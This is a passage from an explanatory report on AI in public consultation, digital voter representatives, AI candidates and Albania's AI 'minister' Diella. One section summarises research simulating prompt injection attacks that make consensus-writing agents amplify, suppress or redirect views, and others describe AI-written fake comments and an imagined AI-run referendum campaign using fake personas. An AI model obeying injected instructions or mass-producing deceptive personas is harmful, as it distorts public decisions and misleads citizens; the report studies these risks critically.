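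How much the errors matter depends on how officials use the results. Makinson and colleagues argue that the order of the themes influences policy more than the exact counts, and that corrections had a negligible effect on the order. But some themes changed rank considerably in their own data. On the question they use as an illustration, Consult ranked one theme first with 318 responses and another second with 277. After officials corrected the results, the first theme fell to second with 250 responses, and the second rose to first with 329. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places.

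The order of themes was steadier in the benefits test, where themes moved half a place on average. But that calculation left out every theme below 5 per cent, so it doesn't measure how well Consult handles rare concerns. Reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of responses as fitting none of the themes, which the Incubator takes as a sign that the list was complete enough. But that is about 3,200 responses, which could include a concern raised by 2 per cent of people.

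The findings on bias are more encouraging. Consult was as accurate for people who reported a disability as for those who did not, and the Department for Transport found no systematic differences between the demographic groups it examined.

All these tests date from 2025 and were run by the teams that built the tools. Current models would probably label comments more accurately. The savings were already large. Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking them. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool cuts the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation by 50 to 70 per cent. But Consult is not yet in routine use. In September 2026 the Incubator for AI was turning away new consultations while it tested the tool on a few live ones, with a wider launch planned for 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support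 policymaking*.

### What governments did with the results

The Scottish consultation drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. The Scottish Government's reply, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, summarised the feedback and set out revised proposals and the next steps towards a law. Governments managed this kind of uptake before AI, but officials told Makinson and colleagues that Consult had let them consider sooner what the responses meant for policy.

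In the water consultation, Consult found that many respondents wanted nationalisation. It was the most common theme on several open questions in the commission's interim summary (2025), and came up, for example, in 28 per cent of 1,112 answers about how the government should direct the industry. But the government had ruled out nationalisation before the commission began its work, so the finding made no difference. The commission instead recommended abolishing Ofwat, the industry's regulator, and ministers agreed.

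Something similar happened with disability benefits. The government's most disputed proposal was to tighten the rules for the main disability benefit. It dropped that change from its bill in July 2025, after a revolt by its own MPs put it at risk of losing a vote in Parliament. Sorting public comments well could not have achieved this, because the government had not consulted on the change.

California's programme, Engaged California, began with recovery from the 2025 Los Angeles fires and then asked state employees how to make government more efficient. Over ten weeks 1,469 of them, well under 1 per cent of the workforce, left 2,477 comments. The Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong. The team had planned to extract a problem and a solution from each comment, count the solutions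 and announce the most common ones. But the comments were long and full of context, and often contained several ideas, so the extracted solutions were too different from one another to group and count.

The team dropped the ranking, which was sensible because it would have looked far more precise than the data allowed. Researchers sorted a random sample of comments by hand and drew up categories, which became 10 themes and 65 subthemes. An LLM then applied these to the remaining comments. It sometimes attached all 65 subthemes to a comment it could not classify, so the engineers rewrote the instructions and labelled the last difficult cases by hand.

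The office says the employees' ideas are "already informing real programs", including a fellowship scheme and a state website that reports results. It does not say how many ideas the state adopted or rejected, so outsiders cannot judge how much difference the exercise made. They can at least check the analysis, because the state has released the raw data, as Government Technology reports. In May 2026 the programme opened to all Californians for the first time, with a questionnaire about AI and work. According to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), the questionnaire closed on 2 July, small group discussions followed, and a report is due later in the year.

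American cities have tried the same thing on a smaller scale. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. One clerk spending ten minutes on each response could read them all in about four months, so Micah Weinberg's belief that this would previously have been impossible for a city government is an exaggeration. Weinberg does not report how accurate the analysis was or what the council did with it.

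In Bowling Green, Kentucky, local leaders spent a month in early 2025 asking residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. They collected ideas and votes with Polis, the program behind vTaiwan, and summarised the results with AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit. Nearly 8,000 people took part and cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas. That is a remarkable number of people for a local consultation, but they were volunteers, and because the plan covers 25 years, it is too early to tell whether anyone will act on their ideas.

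### The AI penalty

Some people may be less willing to take part if they know AI is involved. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this in February 2025 with 1,850 people chosen to match Germany's adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in citizen deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or translating, drawn at random from twelve. The survey randomly attributed three of each person's tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good the process seemed.

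When AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower, against an average rating of 3.95, and ratings of quality were 0.29 points lower. Both differences are statistically clear but small, at about 15 and 22 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty".

The penalty was largest among people who already saw great risks or few benefits in AI. It was small or absent among those who saw many benefits and few risks, or who thought an AI could have a personality or a sense of humour. General attitudes to technology made no difference. People disliked AI most in some of the roles that advocates consider most promising, such as summarising, organising arguments and combining opinions, but they accepted it about as readily as a human for checking facts.

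These results seem to contradict the Habermas Machine experiments, in which participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experience explains the difference, since their respondents had only read about AI, while the Habermas Machine's participants had used it. The studies also measured different things, and someone can dislike the idea of a machine summarising their views but still prefer its summary to a human mediator's. The Habermas Machine experiments included only people who had agreed to take part, so they could not count those who stayed away.

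The German survey is the better guide to recruitment because most people who receive invitations have no experience of such a process. But it measured what people said they would do, and it asked about deliberation, which demands more than a written comment. The risk that using AI will put people off is probably greatest when AI is the subject. In California, the people most worried about what AI will do to their jobs may be the least willing to share their views with a programme that uses AI to analyse them. The state could test this by promising some invitees, chosen at random, that a person will read their response.

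### When AI also writes the comments

Everything so far assumes that people wrote the comments. An LLM can now write every fake comment in a different voice, which the forgers who flooded the FCC in 2017 could not easily do. *Sociopolitical risks of AI* describes how one person with AI could send an agency thousands of plausible comments, more than it could process, forcing it to put up barriers or stop consulting properly.

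Tools like Consult partly solve that problem, because they can sort the extra comments for very little money. But their main product is a count, which worsens another problem, that mass-produced comments can push an objection out of the report. Suppose 600 of 10,000 comments on the bus plan object to closing a stop. That is 6 per cent, enough to be included in the report. If a bus company has an AI write another 10,000 comments on other subjects, the objection falls to 3 per cent and is left out, even though nobody has argued against it and the program has labelled every comment correctly.

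Councils have some defences against floods of fake comments. They can verify names and addresses, though this will put off some real people. They can also treat comments as a source of arguments and use a random survey to find out how many people hold each view. A random survey is much harder to flood because the council chooses whom to ask.

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) expects AI to do the most damage in direct democracy, where citizens can force a public vote on a law by collecting enough signatures. Altman values this power as a "safety valve" that lets out discontent before it becomes dangerous. Until now, forcing a vote has required lawyers to draft the text, volunteers to collect signatures and a long campaign to persuade voters. AI can draft the law, find the people most likely to sign and write a different appeal for each of them, which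 makes such votes cheaper and more frequent.

Altman fears a system that is "more plebiscitary than deliberative, more efficient than legitimate", and illustrates the danger with an imagined European country in 2029. A secretly funded AI detects public anxiety about immigration, drafts a law for mass deportations and organises the signatures within days. Fake personas, including mothers and retired soldiers, argue for the law on thousands of online forums and drown out the opposition. The law passes with 58 per cent of the vote.

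The story is fiction, and its AI is remarkably good at politics. Real citizens would still have to sign the petition and vote for the law, and cheap drafting would also help people who can't afford a lawyer, such as tenants or the residents of an estate about to lose its bus service. Altman's argument is more convincing about volume. A signature threshold works as a filter because signatures are hard to collect. If AI makes them easy to collect, the same threshold will let through many more proposals than voters will study.

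Altman's remedies include watermarks that disclose the use of AI, independent audits of algorithms, and AI systems that serve the public interest. He also proposes a cooling-off period, according to democracy.community's *Will AI Produce a Permanent Plebiscite?*. This is probably the most useful remedy, because a compulsory delay gives opponents time to organise regardless of who wrote the text, whereas a watermark only works if people don't remove it. Requiring more signatures would also slow the process down, but it would hurt volunteers with clipboards more than campaigns with good software.

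### Staff, audits and contracts

Noveck argues in her Reboot Democracy essay that governments can now afford to listen to the public but may not know how. She says most public servants have never had systematic training in whom to consult, what to ask or how to use the answers in making a decision.

Micah Weinberg studies democracy at Carnegie California, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He is hopeful about what AI could do for public deliberation, but writes that "this is not a problem with a technical solution". He thinks the tools exist, but governments lack the staff, legal powers and purchasing rules to control them.

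Weinberg describes how a purchase typically goes wrong. A public body with few technical staff writes a vague specification, and the company interprets it in its own favour. The contract includes accountability terms that nobody can enforce. The public body may have a right to inspect how the system reaches its results, but it waives the right or lacks the skill to use it. Weinberg gives no figures or named contracts to show how common this is, though his account will seem plausible to people who have watched a small council buy software.

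The British cases show that a government can avoid much of this. The Incubator for AI built Consult itself, published the code for anyone to use and released its evaluations, including figures that leave it open to criticism. The Department for Transport worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI research. But these are national bodies that employ data scientists. A city council could download Consult's code for free but might have no one who could tell whether it was working.

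Weinberg therefore wants public bodies to hire people who understand AI and to make a proper audit a condition of renewing any contract. He admits that public-sector pay makes hiring them difficult. He also wants organisers to show participants the AI's summary so they can correct it before decision-makers see it. In his transport example, the 200 residents would see that the draft did not mention their neighbourhood and could say so. This would catch errors that a random check misses, because the people most likely to notice an omission are the ones it affects. It would also take time, and some participants would not come back to review the summary.

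Weinberg's strictest proposal is to bar AI tools from public deliberation unless they pass an independent test showing that they preserve rare and dissenting views as well as human analysts do. None of the British evaluations quite tests this. The Department for Transport's blind comparison comes closest, but it measures how many of the themes identified by human analysts the tool found overall, not how many of the rare ones. Election technology has international monitoring norms, and Weinberg would like bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to help develop similar norms for AI in consultations. Until they do, a council that cannot test a tool itself has no certificate to rely on.

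## Can AI stand in for voters or politicians?

Programs like Consult can only sort the comments that people send in. A digital representative would also cover people who send nothing, because a model would predict what each of them wants. Other proposals would replace politicians rather than voters. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister announced that he had appointed an AI system as a minister.

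### An agent for every citizen

In a 2018 TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a digital representative, an idea he calls augmented democracy. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, start from the fact that parties offer policies in bundles. A voter who likes one party's bus plan and another's taxes has to choose between the two bundles. Bundles save time, since hardly anyone could study every proposal, but no bundle suits everyone who votes for it. Under augmented democracy, each citizen's software agent would consider every proposal separately and either advise the citizen how to vote or cast the vote itself.

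To build an AI stand-in for a voter, a council might ask a resident about her age, district and politics, or ask her to choose between pairs of proposals, such as a night bus and a cycle lane. A language model uses her answers to predict how she would vote on a proposal she has never seen. The council then counts residents' predicted votes as it would real ones.

Each agent would answer to one person, who could switch suppliers if she distrusted hers. Gudiño and colleagues think this competition among suppliers reduces the risk of manipulation, but they admit that no supplier is immune to it and that many companies keep their training data secret.

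### What the Brazilian test measured

Gudiño and colleagues tested the idea with data from Brazucracia, a website where volunteers put together a government programme during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. One choice was between investing in clean energy and strengthening a scheme for subsidised pharmacies.

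The researchers split the participants in half. They wrote a short description of each person in one half, such as a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree living in Rio de Janeiro, and added the choices that person had made. They trained six language models further on these texts. Then they gave the models descriptions of people in the other half and asked which proposal in each pair the person had picked.

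Llama 2, the most accurate of the six models, was right 76.7 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newer Llama 3 did worse than Llama 2, so a better general model isn't necessarily a better representative.

In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models also did better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so party loyalty could not help predict the choice, the models were still right between 65 and 77 per cent of the time. But the bundle rule is a fairly weak baseline. Some proposals appeal to nearly everyone, and a program that always picked the more popular one would also do better than chance.

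Researchers often call such a model a "digital twin", but the term overstates what this test involved. The models received only a description of the person they were predicting, and none of that person's choices. They would therefore predict identical votes for two liberal 26-year-old men in Rio with master's degrees. Even a much stronger model could not distinguish between them, because it would have the same description for both.

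The results were more impressive for the group as a whole. Gudiño and colleagues scored each proposal by how often people chose it:

win rate = times people chose the proposal / times it appeared in a pair

They then tried to estimate the win rates for all 267 participants from the choices of a few. The choices of a random 5 per cent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predictions of some other participants' choices, from a model trained on those 13 or so people, raised the figure to about 75 per cent. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. Predictions that are right on average are useful to a pollster with a small sample, but a voter needs her own agent to predict her choices correctly.

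All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives or centrists, and graduates' choices more accurately than those of people without a degree, even after the researchers balanced the training data. Some answers also depended on which proposal came first, and in some cases a model gave consistent answers less than 70 per cent of the time. Gudiño and colleagues conclude that LLMs are not ready for a full system of augmented democracy.

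### Does more personal data help?

One improvement is to learn more about each person. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions, then gave the transcripts to a language model to create an agent simulating each person. The agents matched about 69 per cent of people's answers to a long-running social survey. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. No representative could be expected to do much better than that, so the agents' score should be compared with 81 per cent rather than 100.

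A larger set of tests was less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) reports 19 studies that compared Americans with their "digital twins", models built from each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 164 measures, the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The extra personal data helped to show how people differed from one another but did little to predict a particular person's exact answer. The twins also did better for people who were educated, well off or politically moderate, which partly repeats the Brazilian result with different models and in a different country.

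These findings conflict less than they seem to. A general survey includes many questions whose answers can largely be predicted from a person's background and outlook, while Peng and colleagues covered a wide range of experiments and products. A person's view on closing a particular bus stop is probably harder to predict, because it may depend on a sister who lives two streets away.

Accuracy scores also cannot capture how people change their minds when they listen to each other. The commuter wanted the fast bus until she listened to the wheelchair user. A model trained on her earlier answers would still vote for the fast bus, and anyone who checked its vote against those answers would find it correct.

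### How a small bias reverses a vote

An AI agent that is right 80 per cent of the time may be accurate enough for a vote if its mistakes in one direction cancel out its mistakes in the other.

Suppose 52 per cent of the city's voters support the main-roads plan, and the council counts their agents' votes instead of theirs. The result is:

reported support = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

Here s is the true share of supporters, a is how often the agents are right about supporters, and b is how often they are right about opponents. The second term counts the opponents whom the agents wrongly record as votes in favour. If the agents are right about 80 per cent of each group, the council gets 0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.512, so the plan still wins, but by a smaller margin. The table adds two cases in which the agents are right more often about one side than the other.

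| Right about supporters | Right about opponents | Right overall | Reported support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 51.2% |
| 75% | 85% | 79.8% | 46.2% |
| 85% | 75% | 80.2% | 56.2% |

In the middle row, the plan loses even though most people want it and the agents' overall accuracy is almost the same as in the other rows. A company could truthfully advertise all three systems as 80 per cent accurate. In a vote this close, the result flips if the agents are only about 2.4 percentage points less accurate for supporters than for opponents.

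Random mistakes are less likely to change the outcome in a bigger electorate. With 1,000 voters and agents that are equally accurate for both sides, chance alone would reverse this result about one time in six, while with 100,000 voters it would almost never happen. But when the agents misjudge one side's voters more often, adding voters doesn't help, because the additional errors also favor the other side.

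Such a gap could easily arise here. Opponents are easier to identify by address than supporters, because most opponents live on the outlying estates while supporters are scattered across the city. The Brazilian models were less accurate for conservatives and for people without degrees, which would matter in any vote that divided people along those lines.

The council could correct the count by asking a random sample of residents to vote themselves and measuring how far off their agents were. To estimate support to within 2 percentage points, the council would need about 2,400 sampled votes without any agents. With agents that are right 80 per cent of the time, the simplest correction would still need about 1,900, a fifth fewer.

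Advocates can fairly reply that election results also misrepresent what people want. If 40 per cent of the plan's supporters turn out and 50 per cent of its opponents do, the plan gets 46.4 per cent of the vote, which is almost the same error. Digital representatives would at least count the people who stayed at home. But someone who stays at home knows she has not voted and can turn up next time, whereas someone whose agent voted against her wishes may never find out. She could ask to approve each vote before the agent casts it, but then she would have to study the proposals, which the agent was supposed to spare her.

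### Sending a stand-in to the discussion

A representative in a discussion has to argue as well as vote. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to critique the draft statement in a person's place, which is one step of the Habermas Machine process.

They judge that a stand-in represents someone well if the process ends in a result that is as good for the participants as the one they would have reached themselves. Copying a person's exact words is too strict a test, because two differently worded objections may have the same effect. It can also be too lenient, because small differences can grow as the discussion continues.

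The researchers used data from 2,290 people in the UK, training models on some of them and testing on 462 others who had discussed different questions. For each person, a model read the question, the person's written opinion and the draft statement, then responded to the draft. One participant objected to a wealth tax because rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. The larger trained model kept that point, agreeing with the draft but warning against a tax that drove people away. The smaller one left out the objection and wrote that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well".

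When models trained to stand in for participants wrote every critique in a group, the final statement scored about as well as the one based on real critiques. Models without the extra training did clearly worse. However, another model produced these scores by estimating how much each participant would agree, and no participants read the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement would be the most solid test.

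Stand-ins without the extra training lowered the score even when they replaced only one person. But when the researchers had a larger language model compare the new statements with the ones based on real critiques, it judged that replacing one person made little difference, whichever model wrote the critique. Jarrett and colleagues think this is probably because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. Judging representatives by outcomes therefore cannot show whether a stand-in represented the person faithfully or the process ignored that person. If the mediator would have ignored the wheelchair user's objection anyway, a stand-in that never mentions the hospital leads to the same statement and gets a good score.

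The study offers little support for replacing citizens, because its stand-ins needed a written opinion from each person on the question at hand. Jarrett and colleagues want to use them for simulation, so that designers can test a procedure cheaply before real people use it. They explicitly do not recommend the stand-ins as "substitutes for human accountability in decision-making".

Newer work has moved on to representing organisations. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) models Swiss political parties by building an agent for each lawmaker from their legislative record and having agents from the same party deliberate. The aim is to bring out disagreements that a party's official statements omit. This seems more promising than predicting private citizens, because lawmakers leave a long public record and can object if an agent misrepresents them.

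Agents that exchange text are also open to prompt injection, the hidden instructions that Schneier warned about. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks on a system that writes consensus statements, using data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment. The attacks were designed to amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the consensus, and their success depended on how opinion was divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. Models that reasoned before answering were more robust. With digital representatives, an attacker could word a proposal so that voters' agents favoured it, without persuading the voters themselves.

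### AI candidates and what the polls found

Several campaigns have offered voters a single AI politician. Early examples include SAM in New Zealand, Alisa in Russia and Leader Lars in Denmark. Gudiño and colleagues observe that these attracted more attention from the media than from voters. Leader Lars was the chatbot figurehead of the Synthetic Party, which never collected enough signatures to get on the ballot.

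In Tama, a city of about 150,000 people on the edge of Tokyo, a candidate for mayor in 2018 promised to let AI run the city's policy and received 4,013 votes. In 2022 the "AI mayor" received 516. In 2024 a businessman in Brighton stood for the British Parliament as "AI Steve", with a chatbot that collected voters' views, and received 179 votes. The same year, a librarian in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor on a promise to let a chatbot make all his decisions and received 327 votes, about 3 per cent. In each case the law required a human candidate, so voters were choosing a person who promised to follow an AI system and could have stopped at any time.

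Polls suggest much more interest. In 2019, IE University in Spain surveyed 2,576 people in eight European countries, and 25 per cent favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In its *European Tech Insights* survey two years later, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured reducing the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an algorithm. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of people in Britain were against the idea.

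The questions were different, so the results don't show that support doubled in two years. The 2021 question combined AI with a smaller parliament, which is popular with people who dislike politicians even without AI. It also came before ChatGPT, when few respondents had used anything like the system they were asked to imagine.

In 2024 research cited by Gudiño and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of participants would approve of an arrangement that gave politicians 75 per cent of the weight in a decision and AI 25 per cent. People were more willing to give AI some weight on technical questions, though even there they preferred human experts. The surveys suggest that many people would accept AI having a minor say in decisions, but the election results suggest that few will vote for it. However, all of these candidates were outsiders who would probably have lost without a chatbot too.

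### Albania appoints a minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft, according to AP. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his new cabinet as the minister responsible for public procurement, the contracts through which the state buys goods, services and building work.

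Corruption in these contracts is a serious problem in Albania and an obstacle to its hopes of joining the European Union by 2030. Rama promised that public tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". Tirana Times (2025) reported his argument that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. The argument has some merit, because a program has no personal interests that someone could appeal to or threaten, and one that scored every bid by the same published rules would remove some chances for officials to cheat.

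The appointment had little legal substance. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that Albanian ministers must be mentally competent adult citizens, so observers viewed the title as symbolic. President Bajram Begaj's decree on the new government did not make Diella a minister in the ordinary sense. Tirana Times reports that the decree's third article gave Rama direct responsibility for the system. Rama, who had announced that Diella would be independent of politicians, was therefore legally answerable for it from the start.

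When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The actor Anila Bisha later sued the government, alleging it had used her face and voice for the avatar without permission. The government denies misusing her likeness.

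### The investigation of the agency

On 16 December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced the results of an investigation into AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. A court had placed the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025) reports that prosecutors accuse the two of working with criminal intermediaries to control tenders and intimidate people.

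IntelliNews later reported, based on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Prosecutors charged the director, the deputy director and the owners of two technology companies, but had not indicted any of them by mid-August 2026. On 26 August, police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman whom prosecutors describe as a central figure in the group (Tirana Times, 2026).

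None of this has yet been proved in court, and the contracts under suspicion do not include the development of Diella. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes much further than the prosecutors and calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. The published charges show that the officials in charge of the system are suspected of corruption in other contracts, which is damaging, but not that anyone created Diella to hide it.

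Some stories about Diella are false. A report that prosecutors had taken it offline for accepting a 14-bitcoin bribe came from a Croatian satirical website, according to Himara.gr's *Arrest of Albania's AI Minister for Corruption?*. Tirana Times reports that pro-Kremlin channels also spread false stories about Diella a few weeks before the real investigation became public.

The case raises a fair question about Rama's original promise. Alfapress' *New York Times*, an account of that newspaper's reporting, describes a worry that whoever controls an AI minister could program it to ignore some evidence of corruption. It also quotes a more hopeful expert, Dr Hoxhaj, who says the government has not interfered in the investigation. If so, Albania's best recent evidence of progress against corruption is the work of human prosecutors independent enough to investigate the agency that runs Diella.

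Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Even a perfectly impartial program for scoring the bids could have missed the threat, because its data would have shown only an appeal and then a withdrawal. Software might flag an unusual number of withdrawn appeals against one agency's tenders, but someone with the power to investigate would still have to find out why they were withdrawn.

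### What Diella had done by late 2026

There is no public evidence that Diella has ever decided a tender. DW found it still greeting visitors to e-Albania and answering simple questions. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told DW that it was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system", and that outsiders did not know what data it relied on or who maintained it. In a later DW report, he still saw no public sign that it was making decisions on its own.

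A year after Rama put Diella in charge of tenders, his government was still planning to introduce AI into procurement. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government statement available by September 2026, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of doing so by autumn of the following year.

In November 2026 Rama described two rather different goals for AI in public procurement. At the Paris Peace Forum he spoke of procurement carried out entirely with AI, according to *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*, from the Albanian news site 24 Orë. The same month, he presented a new model of centralised purchasing in Tirana. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the official summary by the Media and Information Agency, states that technology will support every stage while humans make the decisions. Rama said the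 government was ready to start building the new electronic system.

Rama's speech gives the clearest description so far of what Diella is supposed to do. Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers to assemble a virtual file on each company, so that bidders no longer have to collect certificates from different offices. This task is modest and useful, and mistakes should be fairly easy to spot. Rama also said that Diella would supervise how technical specifications are written, price limits are calculated and bids are evaluated. Those tasks matter far more, because a specification that only one company can meet often settles a tender before anyone bids.

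Despite the promise of human decisions, the official who signs the contract may have little left to decide if Diella helps to write the specification and also assesses the bids. According to IntelliNews, the government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable but has not fully explained how it will oversee tenders. An audit would need to record what the system recommended, who overruled it and why, and losing bidders would need to see that record before the deadline to appeal.

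Rama also defended Albania's existing record. By his figures, the share of procurement procedures negotiated directly without a prior notice fell from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts received only one bid, compared with 32.3 per cent in the EU. These figures don't rule out rigging, since companies can arrange for a rival to submit a losing bid. But if the figures are right, most of the improvement came before Diella existed, from changes to the rules and to how officials applied them.

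The November plan also relies on institutional and legal reform. A specialised central body will buy on behalf of ministries, with help from the United Nations' procurement agency, and the government has drafted further changes to bring the law into line with EU directives. The plan is therefore harder to call techno-solutionist than the September 2025 announcement that giving a chatbot the title of minister would end corruption.

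## Would better decisions by AI be legitimate?

Diella's record cannot show whether an AI that made good decisions would have the right to make them. Suppose the bus council tests a program for ten years, and every year the program's network serves residents better than the planners' network. The council then proposes to let the program's timetable take effect without a vote. Accuracy is no longer in doubt, but the wheelchair user who loses her stop can still ask why she should accept the result.

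*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it. Long before AI, philosophers debated whether good results are enough to make power legitimate, and most positions on AI rule follow from that debate.

### The case from results

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher describes pure instrumentalists as people who think a procedure is legitimate solely because of what it achieves, such as less crime or greater well-being. On this view, an election is a tool that people should replace if they find a better one.

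Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, builds a case for AI rule from three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those are.
2. It should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
3. In some areas of science, engineering, and social and economic policy, AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies.

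It seems to follow that society should let AI make policy in those areas. Sætra calls the defence shallow because it still has to survive objections, and he considers it void unless the third premise comes true.

Sætra tests this question with a thought experiment. A society finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin, which takes in goals and constraints and returns policies. It outperforms human experts in rigorous tests and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra thinks the society should use the box. For AI that companies build, he adds that people must keep democratic control over society's basic goals and be able to supervise the system, step in when it fails and scale it back.

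Other sympathetic writers also stop short of abolishing voters. Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, traces the hope for rational rule from Enlightenment monarchs through Soviet planners to futurists who want an "AI sovereign". He considers the gradual replacement of human government by algorithms "desirable and inevitable", but wants citizens to have their own software for monitoring the state and organising against it. Paul Burgess (2022) examines algorithms in democracy through four hypothetical cases, and Lazar and Manuali cite him as relatively favourable to AI politicians.

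The older version of the argument concerns epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. Nobody should enforce a guilty verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks an ignorant electorate has no better claim to be obeyed. In one scheme he has defended, voters state their preferences and take a short test of political knowledge, and statisticians estimate what the public would have chosen if everyone had scored well. This resembles a digital representative, except that it predicts the choices of hypothetical, better-informed voters.

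The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea in which a superintelligent system could work out what everyone would want if they knew more and thought faster, and then steer humanity towards it. Hughes scathingly compares this to a Communist Party that claims to know the workers' true interests better than the workers do.

Brennan's best known opponent is David Estlund. Danaher summarises the argument that Estlund wanted to resist:

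1. Some outcomes are better than others regardless of the procedure that produces them, and they are the standard for judging procedures.
2. In any society, some people know better than others what those outcomes are.
3. Procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people hold most or all of the power.
4. Authority should therefore belong to a knowledgeable elite.

Danaher observes that people could favour algorithms for the same reason. Estlund accepts that some people know more than others but denies that this gives them authority over anyone. He also objects that a test of knowledge gives some groups an advantage. Extra votes for graduates, for example, would favour the kinds of people who go to university and give more weight to any biases they share.

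A computer program belongs to no class or race, but it can still pick up the biases of its makers and its data, so this second objection may still apply. It is harder for a program to meet Estlund's further requirement that a ruler's claim be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Residents may all agree that the program is clever but reasonably disagree about whether it is wise, because they disagree about what a bus network is for.

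Sætra's answer is that people would settle such questions themselves and leave only the means to AI. But goals and means are hard to separate. Suppose residents agree, after a long debate about values, that passenger numbers and access both matter. The program still has to weigh one against the other:

score = w × passengers + (1 − w) × access

If the main-roads map earns 100 points for passengers and 70 for access, and the estates map earns 80 and 100, the estates map wins when w, the weight on passengers, is below 0.6, and the main-roads map wins when it is above. A debate about the good society is unlikely to settle whether w should be 0.55 or 0.65, so whoever sets w chooses the map. The council could put the two maps to a vote instead, but people would then be deciding on bus routes themselves again.

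Sætra concedes that technical questions are political too, and he has become more cautious. In Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says democracies always contain some technocracy but should be wary of going "all out".

### Six things democracy is for

Lazar and Manuali list six values that democratic institutions serve. Three of them matter regardless of the results:

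- **Equality:** every citizen has the same right to contribute to the decisions that ultimately control political power.
- **Authorisation:** those who govern act with the people's permission and answer to them.
- **Participation:** people can exercise civic virtue by taking part in public life, which some philosophers consider part of living well.

The other three are practical:

- **Conciliation:** people with opposed interests can live together, because losers have a reason to accept defeat and everyone has a reason to look for compromises.
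- **Transformation:** people change what they want by dealing with one another.
- **Collective intelligence:** decisions improve because they draw on what many people know.

The assumption that AI decides well covers at most the last of these. The effect on the others depends on what the AI does. The table also applies Lazar and Manuali's reasoning to combinations they do not discuss.

| Value | AI summarises | AI aggregates | AI represents |
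|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Survives if the summary is even-handed | Hard to verify | Survives if agents serve everyone equally well |
| Authorisation | May improve, as officials hear more | Weak if the result is binding | Weak unless people can overrule their agents |
| Participation | May improve, as taking part gets easier | Shrinks to supplying opinions | Mostly lost |
| Conciliation | Survives if losers trust the summary | New compromises, but no clear rule | No clear gain for losers |
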